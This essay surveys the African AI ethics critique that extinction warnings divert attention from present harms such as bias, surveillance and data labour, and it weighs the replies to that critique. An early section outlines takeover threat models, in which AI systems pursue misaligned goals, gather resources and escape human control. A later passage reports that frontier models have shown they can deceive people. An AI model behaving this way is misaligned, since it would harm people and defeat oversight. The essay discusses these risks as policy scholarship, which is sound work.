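# Present harms before existential risk: the critique in African AI ethics and the replies to it

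## Existential risk, present harms and the African debate

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and governments have argued in public about which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve attention first. Some warn that advanced AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Critics answer that AI systems and the work of making them already harm people, and that warnings of extinction draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and the taking of data. In Africa the argument is also about who gets to decide. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune), and African countries largely use systems built by companies elsewhere. Scholars in and from Africa disagree about what follows from this.

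### What existential risk means

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A risk can be personal, local or global. It can be endurable, meaning that victims recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that they die or irreversibly lose their chances of the life they hoped for. He reserved the term "existential risk" for risks that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes extinction as well as futures in which people survive but can never again become much of what they might have been.

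The definition leaves out disasters that destroy one people and spare the rest. Bostrom classed genocide and permanent enslavement as local terminal risks. He also wrote that the worst disasters people had lived through, including earthquakes, both world wars and AIDS, were "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. He was making a claim about scale, and he said plainly that an endurable risk need not be acceptable. Still, readers on a continent that has known slavery, genocide and the worst of the AIDS epidemic might understandably take offence at this ranking.

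Bostrom argued from this definition that, because nobody can learn from a first existential disaster, governments must act before one happens and accept the moral burdens and economic costs of doing so. He added that national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major risk.

His AI example was a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, whose makers give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Later writers replaced this story with a step-by-step argument, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), of Stanford University and Rutgers University–Newark, summarise in *What Is AI Safety?*. In their summary, AI systems act more on their own as they become more capable, taking long sequences of actions towards distant goals. Those goals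 may not be the ones their developers intended. A developer may reward the wrong thing in training, or a system may learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in other situations. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with a bad goal has reason to gather them at people's expense. If it is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it. Other worries concern AI that people still control, which terrorists or states could use for biological attacks, cyberattacks or autonomous warfare.

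Much of the work on preventing such outcomes is called "AI safety", and part of the dispute is over what that term covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would apply it to any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and surveillance. They concede that many people in the field use it more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

Longtermism comes up when critics ask where the concern with extinction comes from. It is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and it rests on three claims: that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be a very great many of them, and that people alive now can predictably affect how their lives go. The argument depends heavily on how many future people there could be. If humanity lasted another ten million years, about a hundredth of the time for which Earth may stay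 habitable, and kept to recent population levels, some quadrillion people would be born, roughly ten thousand for everyone who has ever lived. On those figures, even a small cut in the chance of extinction can look more valuable than a large benefit to people alive today. A stronger version of the view puts improving the long-term future ahead of all other moral priorities.

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes the effective altruism movement as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and trying to act on the findings. Many longtermists belong to the movement, but its members have also put a great deal of money into present problems. MacAskill credits them with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets in 2016, the same year they promoted technical research on AI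 safety. Malaria kills mostly African children, so this spending shows that effective altruists do not care only about the far future. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that longtermist reasoning could pull money away from bednets.

### How the dispute became public in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, brought the quarrel to a wide audience. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs, as well as about "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and the loss of control over civilisation. The institute now counts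 31,810 signatures.

The first work the signatories cited in support was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The four rejected the campaign in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute DAIR. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of the four told a reporter, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The charge is somewhat too strong, because the signatories did ask for outside audits and for liability when AI causes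 harm. But they wrote nothing about discrimination or the workers who label data.

Critics also attacked the philosophy behind the letter. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had pointed to the longtermism of its supporters and organisers, a view that some critics trace to the eugenics movement. The institute has a documented tie to effective altruism, as MacAskill listed it in 2019 among the organisations that endorsed the Centre's definition.

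The second warning was a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sara Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The statement does not mention present harms, but the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was already defending work on both problems. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he spoke of addressing "immediate AI risks" such as misinformation as well as the threat to human existence.

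Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The official list of the 28 countries that agreed the closing declaration, along with the European Union, includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They were the only African states there, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, first affirms that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights need attention in fields such as housing, employment and justice. It then turns to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though it does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The joint agenda at the end deals only with frontier risk, and critics have since cited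 this as a sign that frontier risk is crowding out attention to present harms.

### Who takes part in the African debate

African AI ethics is a loose body of writing from philosophy, law, computer science and policy research on how people should build, use and govern AI in Africa. Three institutions matter most here. Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute in Cape Town, has long worked on digital access and data. The Global Center on AI Governance studies how AI policy works in practice, and much of its work focuses on Africa. The EthicsLab at the University of Cape Town approaches new technologies through African philosophy and bioethics.

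These groups do not all mean the same thing by safety. At a June 2025 webinar described in the EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance distinguished safety, which concerns whether a system behaves reliably and avoids unintended harm, from ethics, which concerns whether systems and the societies around them are just. His list of safety problems was still broad, and included police profiling of activists in Uganda, voice-cloning fraud in Ghana, and the automation of outsourced jobs that African countries had hoped to win. Jantina de Vries objected that ethics may become less critical once it is treated as part of safety, because people then start to treat political problems as technical ones. Her objection suggests that widening the definition of safety to include present harms may not easily reconcile the two camps, since it may leave safety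 specialists in charge of those harms.

Most of this literature does not start from extinction. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Africa Is a Country, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh of the EthicsLab and the political theorist Scott Timcke count eight ways in which people frame AI on the continent. Some are hopeful, such as the African Union's picture of AI as a shortcut to prosperity, or the praise of cheap tools that work offline. Others concern state control, trade, African languages, or Ubuntu, a family of sub-Saharan ethical ideas that ground morality in relationships and community. None of the eight is about loss of control over AI. Present-harms critics draw mostly on what the essay calls the vulnerability frame, in which Africans appear as people exposed to badly governed systems, and the anti-colonial frame, in which Africa supplies labour, minerals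 and data while others keep the profits. Nyamnjoh and Timcke argue that the vulnerability frame can reduce Africa to a place in need of protection, and that the anti-colonial frame can hide the differences and bargaining power within it.

The anti-colonial frame predates the letters of 2023. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Abeba Birhane, 2020) is one of its best-known statements. Birhane argues that colonial governments ruled by force, whereas technology companies now gain comparable power by owning the digital infrastructure people use to communicate, borrow and do business. Her main example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images. The company presented this as humanitarian help, but Birhane also saw a foreign firm appointing itself the authority on where Africans live. She finds the same attitude in technologists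 who speak of mining a "data rich continent" as though there were no person behind each data point.

Birhane's second charge is that imported systems suit local conditions badly. Mammography screening works in rich countries but does little to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. She expects similar failures from health software that nobody has checked for local use. In Kenya, a planned biometric identity scheme required documents that some minorities had long struggled to obtain, so it risked shutting them out of jobs and travel. Her third charge is that imports create dependence by crowding out local products. The evidence for this is weaker, and her figure that Nigeria imports 90% of its software comes from an advocacy group's web page. She opposes the business model of the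 large technology companies, not AI or even Western AI as such, and she praises a Kenyan team's tool for spotting disease in cassava plants.

Birhane wrote about Africa from Dublin, which is typical of the field. Some of its authors work on the continent and some in the diaspora, and many papers come from teams spread across several continents. "African" therefore describes the subject of this literature more reliably than where its authors live.

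Contributors to the African debate take three main positions on existential risk. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, an international team, hold that present harms should come first and that extinction warnings divert attention from them. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that ordinary failures, such as credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, are already existential for those who suffer them. Abungu and colleagues argue that Africa has its own stake in preventing catastrophe and can work on this and present harms at the same time.

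### From New Delhi to Geneva

After Bletchley, governments met again in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. By then the agenda had moved towards investment and access, and some policymakers told Nolan that it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 countries and organisations that endorsed the closing declaration. Twelve of them are African states, compared with three at Bletchley. Kenya and Rwanda endorsed both declarations, but Nigeria and South Africa are not on the New Delhi list.

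The New Delhi summit's text is mostly about spreading AI more widely, through affordable access, skills, science and energy efficiency. Its short passage on security relies on voluntary measures by industry. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. It also leaves out bias, surveillance and the treatment of data workers, although a critic of extinction warnings might have expected a summit in the Global South to put such present harms at the centre. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that delegates had talked in the corridors about dangers from child safety to loss of control, but that none of this reached the official outcome. In a separate set of voluntary commitments, leading AI companies did promise to strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultures, which African researchers have long asked for.

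That summer the United Nations opened a different forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had set up to give every government an equal seat. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They had the preliminary report of a new 40-member scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. The organisers had also collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to develop and govern AI for itself, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive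 AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first.

Orembo's account of the safety session shows the same divide. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown they could deceive people. A middle group of participants wanted compatible national rules built on common standards. Most governments from the Global South argued about power and capacity instead. A Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified afterwards. Human rights, the protection of children, and gaps in computing power and skills are prominent among them, but loss of control is not. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

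## The case that extinction warnings divert attention and serve Northern interests

The speakers from Pakistan and South Africa in Geneva objected to who writes the standards for AI. Scholars in Africa and abroad had already made a broader objection, to extinction warnings themselves. They argue that the warnings come largely from people who gain from AI, reflect the worries of rich countries, and take attention away from present harms that need it.

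Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) give the most careful academic version of this objection in *AI and the falling sky*. Caesar Atuire holds posts at the University of Ghana and at Oxford. Nancy Jecker works in Seattle and has a second post at the University of Johannesburg, and their three co-authors work in Canada and the United States. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* and draws many of its examples from medicine and American institutions.

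### From headlines to missing voices

The article opens with a Buddhist tale in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare's head. The hare decides that the world is ending and runs, and soon the other animals run too. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues think extinction warnings spread in much the same way. They argue that people give the idea more weight than it deserves because it is dramatic and films have made it easy to picture. Nobody can check it against a record of past cases, as they can with asteroid strikes. Ordinary harms then look trivial by comparison. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, their blog version of the article, they complain that such a catastrophe "sells too well" and that algorithmic bias seems hardly worth worrying about next to it. The comparison goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper.

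Jecker and colleagues also question whether the people giving the warnings are impartial. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to bias a person's judgement. AI companies profit from AI, so a public that relies on them for ethical guidance is relying on a biased adviser. The bias can be unconscious, and it can come from something other than money. Most of the powerful companies are in rich Western countries, where people may mistake local worries for universal ones. As evidence that industry has a large part in the debate, Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidelines by Jobin and co-authors, and Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, which they read as showing a shift in authorship from universities to companies.

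This evidence concerns AI ethics in general. A company has a conflict of interest when it writes about extinction, and arguably a worse one when it writes about bias, because fixing bias costs it money now. The evidence is a good reason to want independent people running the whole debate, but a weaker reason to discount extinction warnings in particular.

Jecker and colleagues also blame effective altruists and longtermists, whom they see as a very narrow group claiming to speak for everyone. MacAskill asks his readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do today. In response, Jecker and colleagues cite a 2022 Time article that described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. The technology industry that helps to fund the movement is not much more varied.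 In 2021 men made up nearly three-quarters of the American workforce in science and technology, and white people close to two-thirds. Jecker and colleagues also consider the movement's utilitarian ethics, which aims at the greatest total good, characteristically Western. They say it undervalues the ties of community that many other traditions start from. Their example is Ubuntu, which they take to permit some partiality towards people alive now.

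They also worry that a large enough number of future people could justify sacrificing the interests of people alive now. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone following this logic would pay for malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". They report that MacAskill concedes that longtermism would move resources away from the global poor.

These criticisms may be fair to longtermism but not apply to many of the people who signed the 2023 statement. An AI that wiped out humanity would kill everyone alive at the time, and a person can want to prevent that without caring how many people might live in ten million years. Jecker and colleagues come close to overlooking this when they argue that people who never exist because AI has ended humanity are not wronged by never existing. Philosophers disagree about that claim, but it doesn't address the deaths of people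 alive at the time. Jecker and colleagues do allow that longtermism does not logically commit anyone to fear of AI, but people can also fear AI without being longtermists.

Jecker and colleagues again cite the review by Jobin and co-authors to show that African voices are missing. By their account, the United States and Britain together produced more than a third of the guidelines, and no African or South American country appeared. They also cite the World Economic Forum, which reported in 2018 that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. People who generate no data have little influence on systems that learn from data, and Jecker and colleagues expect this to marginalize them further.

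Companies and governments had written those guidelines by 2019, four years before the extinction letters. African countries were already missing from AI ethics when it was mostly about principles such as preventing harm and reducing risk. Removing extinction from the agenda would therefore not, on its own, bring Africans into the discussion.

Jecker and colleagues also think the warnings divert attention from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They argue that halting AI while doing little about these would be inconsistent. That seems right, though a reader could equally conclude that governments should do more about all of them, and the 2023 statement did name pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI. Jecker and colleagues think the warnings also draw attention away from AI's benefits. Their examples are AlphaFold, the DeepMind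 system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that researchers found with the help of AI. Slowing AI down could deprive people of such treatments.

The last item covers five present harms: bias, false output, the displacement of artists, misinformation and the loss of privacy. One striking example is a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. The five don't include data work, which is central to most African versions of the critique, and only the blog post mentions the exploitation of labour. The item also cites a 2023 survey by Nature in which most of 1,600 scientists voiced concerns about immediate problems, with 58% naming biased data and 55% naming fraud. But Nature was asking about AI tools in science, so these answers are unsurprising and are little evidence of how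 scientists would rank extinction.

Jecker and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than all this suggests. Their abstract begins with the charge that headline-grabbing existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats, but they end by calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. In a summary table, they advise readers to do so without assuming that longtermism is the best response. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, could probably agree with that. The conclusion also fits badly with the fable, in which the hare is wrong about the world ending and a lion stops the stampede by telling the animals not to be afraid. Jecker and colleagues claim only that the people who warn about AI have received too much attention, not that they are wrong, so citing the article as a dismissal of existential risk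 overstates its argument.

### Gebru, Birhane and Nyabola on whom AI is for

The critique is older than the extinction letters, and it first targeted optimism. *Timnit Gebru and the fight to make artificial intelligence work for Africa* appeared in the Mail & Guardian in June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa and left at 15, when Ethiopia went to war with Eritrea. She later co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she says the company forced her out and Google says she resigned. She complained that Google was too focused on the good it would do in the distant future to worry about the harm it might be doing now. She blamed longtermism, which she said had "taken a really big hold in Silicon Valley" and gave engineers an excuse to neglect poverty, racism and whole regions of the world.

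Birhane told the same reporter that longtermism was "preoccupied with first-world problems" and was taking "a lot of air, attention, funding" from scholars of colour who audit datasets and algorithms. Her version of the distraction argument is unusually concrete because she named the work she thought was losing attention and funding, but she gave no figures for the funding.

The following spring, Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* responded to the pause letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, and said that they had proposed the same in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and turned the discussion to imaginary digital minds. Margaret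 Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter set out priorities and a story about AI that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Gebru makes the most ambitious version of this argument in a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the last century and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). They say that racist and sexist attitudes survive in the movement, that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power,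 and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their remedy as building well-scoped systems instead.

On this view, people who promise utopia and people who fear extinction both expect an all-powerful machine and treat its makers as the most important people alive. Torres has written that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that a label covering such loosely connected beliefs explains anything about Silicon Valley. Even if the beliefs do share a history, that history cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous. It may explain why certain people began to worry, but the worry could still be correct. Gebru and Torres also want nobody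 to build such a machine, so on that question they are closer to the pause letter than either side's tone suggests.

Birhane later challenged optimists directly in an interview with the AI Now Institute before the New Delhi summit. She attacked the slogan "AI for good", under which companies and international bodies present AI as a remedy for hunger or poor schooling. She thinks such problems need political decisions, and that the slogan helps companies deflect criticism. It scares her that African governments accept that AI will let the continent "leapfrog" into prosperity, and she wants them to demand sound evidence of benefit before they buy. Although she was not talking about extinction, her demand is in tension with the position of Jecker and colleagues, who count lost benefits among the drawbacks of slowing AI down. The critics agree that extinction should not come first, but they disagree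 about how much AI is worth having.

In an August 2025 interview with the Nigerian magazine The Republic, Nanjala Nyabola, a political analyst and lawyer in Nairobi, asked the question behind much of this critique: "Who do we imagine AI is built by and built for?" She too rejects leapfrogging, as a "magic wand" that would fix Africa's problems without Africans taking part. Her example is a woman who walks 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water. If that woman were asked to design an AI system, Nyabola says, the water it uses would be one of her first concerns, whereas today's designers leave it until later. The example makes the general complaint about missing voices much easier to assess, because it shows something specific that a different designer would have noticed.

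### The distraction argument in premises

The claim about attention is the one that would matter most to a government deciding what to work on. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Governments, funders, journalists and the public have limited attention and money to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Extinction warnings take a large share of both.
3. Without the warnings, much of that share would go to present harms.
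4. Present harms have a better claim to it.
5. So extinction warnings leave present harms with less than they ought to have.

Premise 1 is clearly true of any one day or budget. It is less certain over several years, because interest in the dangers of AI can grow. If extinction warnings draw in people who had never thought about AI, total attention could grow so much that present harms receive no less of it, even if extinction takes a large share.

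Premise 3 needs more support than it usually gets. A longtermist donor who gave up on AI might fund pandemic research or malaria nets rather than help data workers in Nairobi. A newspaper that dropped an extinction story might run a football story instead. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this premise with survey experiments and found no distraction among the people they surveyed, though survey responses may not predict how a ministry sets its budget.

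Premise 4 is partly a value judgement and partly an estimate of how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance near zero will accept the premise at once, while someone who puts it at one in ten, and soon, probably will not. The distraction argument therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is, though critics sometimes use it as if it let them avoid that question.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument differently. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. They find both premises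 largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A critic could fairly raise this as a conflict of interest, but would still have to find the mistake in the reasoning.

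### Motives, knowledge and attention

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three separate claims as one. The motives claim is that people who warn of extinction gain money, status or influence from doing so. The knowledge claim is that a narrow group decides which dangers count and barely considers African experience. The attention claim is that the warnings leave less attention for present harms, and only this claim is the distraction argument.

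The attention claim could be false even if the motives claim and the knowledge claim were both true. Suppose that every company head who signed the 2023 statement did so to impress investors, and that no African had any say in the wording. Suppose also that the statement alarmed legislators who had been ignoring AI, and that they passed a law requiring outside audits of all widely used systems, for bias as well as for dangerous abilities. The warning would then have led to action on present harms.

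Extinction warnings can also divert attention from present harms when nobody has bad motives or ignores African voices. Researchers in Accra and Nairobi with no stake in any AI company could publish a sincere warning about loss of control, and a data protection office with a handful of staff could then spend its year on that warning while complaints about lending apps pile up.

The remedy also differs for each claim. If the problem is motives, disclosure rules and independent panels would help. If it is missing knowledge, African researchers need seats, money and real influence over the agenda. If it is scarce attention, neither remedy would give an overworked regulator more time, so somebody has to decide what that regulator will leave undone.

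*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a milder version of the case. It says that existential risk should not be "downplayed entirely", but questions the Northern habit of ranking it above everything else. It argues that harms already within reach would hit the Global South much harder, and points to the misinformation that troubled Kenya even before large language models. University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) is sharper. It describes "safety" as one of "the anxieties of the designer and the proprietor" and ties such debates to a history of extraction. The phrase fits a good deal of corporate writing on safety, but the danger may still be real. If the owners did lose control of a dangerous system, people who owned no part of it would suffer too.

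Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, make a related distinction between assessing a particular risk and the politics of talking about it. Writing from Norway and Ireland, they suggest that the two camps should borrow from ordinary risk management and rate each danger by its likelihood and impact. They note that a chemical company can deal with spills while it prepares for the failure of its whole business model. They allow that if attention really is scarce, it might even be right to suppress some lines of work. They also admit that critics like Gebru and Torres, who see talk of existential risk as a political act in itself, are unlikely to rate risks this way.

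The comparison with a company makes AI governance look better than it is. AI has no equivalent of a chemical company's board, which answers for both the spills and the long-term plan. The people most exposed to AI's present harms also have the least say in long-term planning. Much of the African critique objects to this arrangement.

### What a speaker's interests can show

A 2023 editorial in Nature compared extinction warnings to a magician's trick that draws the eye from the real issue and suits technology companies. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, answers the claim about motives with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its rubber seals warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, the launch went ahead, and seven people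 died. Price concludes that good institutions look past attacks on the character of the person giving a warning. He adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Price makes an exception for motives that bear on whether the advice is credible, and the argument of Jecker and colleagues falls under that exception. Outsiders cannot easily check what a company says about its own unreleased systems, so the company's interests matter. They are a reason to look for people who have studied the question and don't have those interests, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to criticise the industry freely, and Yoshua Bengio, a university scientist. Either could be mistaken, but a company's profits do not explain their worry.

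His rule about stakes also limits where Birhane's demand for evidence applies. It is sensible to demand evidence from a company selling software to a health ministry, because the ministry can usually wait for a trial. But if a catastrophe can happen only once, conclusive evidence would arrive too late to prevent it.

It is still odd for companies to advertise their own product as deadly. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of theirs. Seymour (2026) offers an explanation in *The extinction pitch*, written after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10%. Seymour calls such statements "criti-hype", a term he takes from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both relies on hype and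 adds to it. He does not doubt that both men mean what they say, but he thinks their belief is useful to the company because it supplies a reason to keep building, which is that careless people will make the dangerous machine if careful people do not. The warnings have not scared off investors either, who he says value Anthropic at $965 billion.

This is better than accusing people of lying, because it explains how honest researchers can end up serving their employer's interests. Seymour also argues separately that a language model has no goals of its own, and so cannot come to want anything that would lead it to turn on people. The argument about hype is unnecessary if he is right about that, and does not make the danger any smaller if he is wrong.

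### The exchange in the Journal of Medical Ethics

*AI and the falling sky* drew several short replies. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, supports it and takes its claim about motives further. Tumilty, who works at the University of Texas Medical Branch, argues that longtermists weigh abstract and uncertain benefits for a limitless number of future people against concrete harms to living ones, in a way that tends to favour their own status, power and profit. She adds that present harms are inconvenient for an industry that likes to "move fast and break things". This fills a gap in the original article, which explains why a company's view might be biased without quite explaining why the bias would favour talk of extinction. A company can promise to prevent a future disaster without changing its current product, which it would have to do to make that product fairer.

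In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) spell out the most alarming implication of strong longtermism, that it might permit or even require harming large numbers of living people for the sake of enough future ones. They note that many critics find this absurd. But they want to keep duties to future generations, so they propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that weighs present needs with future risks and draws on several ethical traditions. Jecker and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion, so the two sides largely agree on the goal. However, a general call for balance does not settle what to do when one budget cannot cover both present needs and future risks.

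Bao and co-authors accept that existential risk attracts attention but deny that it attracts resources to match. They argue that people see it as distant, so it appears in speeches as a cautionary note but seldom leads to practical programmes. They propose using the public's interest in it to draw people into AI ethics as a whole. If they are right, premise 2 of the distraction argument is only half true, because the warnings take up much of the discussion but receive only a modest share of the money. Campaigners against present harms could then make use of the same appeal that makes catastrophe "sell too well". An African labour organiser might reasonably ask how alarm about AI catastrophe would raise anyone's wages, and the answer would depend on whether the resulting laws included labour rules.

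The five original authors answered later in 2024 with a two-page rejoinder, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). Its title returns to the accusing tone of the first abstract. Read alongside the request for a wide-angle lens, it suggests that they still see the warnings themselves as part of the problem, whatever priority they would give the risk itself.

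### Africa as a place to protect

Nyamnjoh and Timcke do not discuss extinction warnings in their Africa Is a Country article, but their concern about the vulnerability frame is a difficulty for anyone who puts present harms at the centre. They call the frame "ethically indispensable" because it draws attention to rights and harms. Yet they worry that its focus on protection can obscure the Africans who contest and shape the technology.

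*AI and the falling sky* is open to this criticism. It mentions Africans mostly as missing from the guidelines and the data, except in the passage on ubuntu, where African philosophers supply part of the argument. Gebru's institute does better because it employs researchers in the places they study. Raesetje Sefala, its research fellow in Johannesburg, told the Mail & Guardian that people in the Global North are making decisions that will affect the Global South, and she wants her government to consult local researchers.

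Birhane's phrase about "first-world problems" carries a similar risk. She aimed it at longtermists in rich countries, and it was a largely fair description of who was setting the agenda in 2022. Applied to the danger itself, it would imply that loss of control over AI is not a subject for researchers in Kampala or Lagos. Nyabola's question about who AI is built by and for supports the opposite conclusion, since deciding which future dangers deserve study is one of the ways people shape a technology.

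## African moral philosophy and duties to future people

Jecker and colleagues call the utilitarian ethics behind longtermism characteristically Western, and offer ubuntu as an example of a morality that starts from relationships instead. African philosophers have also written a good deal about the dead, the unborn and what the living owe to both. Most of that work makes it hard to extend the argument and call worry about the far future itself a Western import that Africans have no particular reason to share.

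### Adding up lives

In the simplest version of utilitarianism, one estimates how well each person's life goes, adds up the estimates for everyone who ever lives, and prefers the outcome with the larger total. Nobody's welfare counts for more because they are a relative, a neighbour or alive today. When the outcome is uncertain, one weights each possible total by its probability. If a quadrillion people could still be born, then on this reckoning cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as saving a billion lives, and hardly any programme for living people could do as much good.

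The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, presents neglect of the future as a matter of fairness. He writes that it favours "a tiny minority of humans" over the overwhelming majority not yet born.

Besides concern for the future, however, the calculation assumes that the welfare of different people can be added together, that a large enough total can outweigh any individual's claim, and that extra happy people make the world better. Someone could reject all three assumptions and still think it wrong to leave their grandchildren a ruined world. So African ethics may still include duties to future people even if it rejects the calculation.

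### Ubuntu and communal relationship

Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, describes two readings of the relational ethics that writers associate with ubuntu. On one reading, people become fully human through their relationships with others, so the point of community is partly to realise oneself. On the other, which Segun prefers, communal relationships are good in themselves. The main proponent of this second reading is Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria.

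Metz grounds human dignity in a person's "natural capacity to relate harmoniously". An act is right if it honours people for having this capacity, and wrong if it does not, especially if it honours division and ill will. A communal relationship combines identifying with others and showing them solidarity. People identify with one another when they share a way of life, cooperate and think of themselves as "we". They show solidarity when they care how others' lives go and help them for their own sake. Segun points out that this view resembles an ethics of duty more than an ethics of results, and that it can support individual rights.

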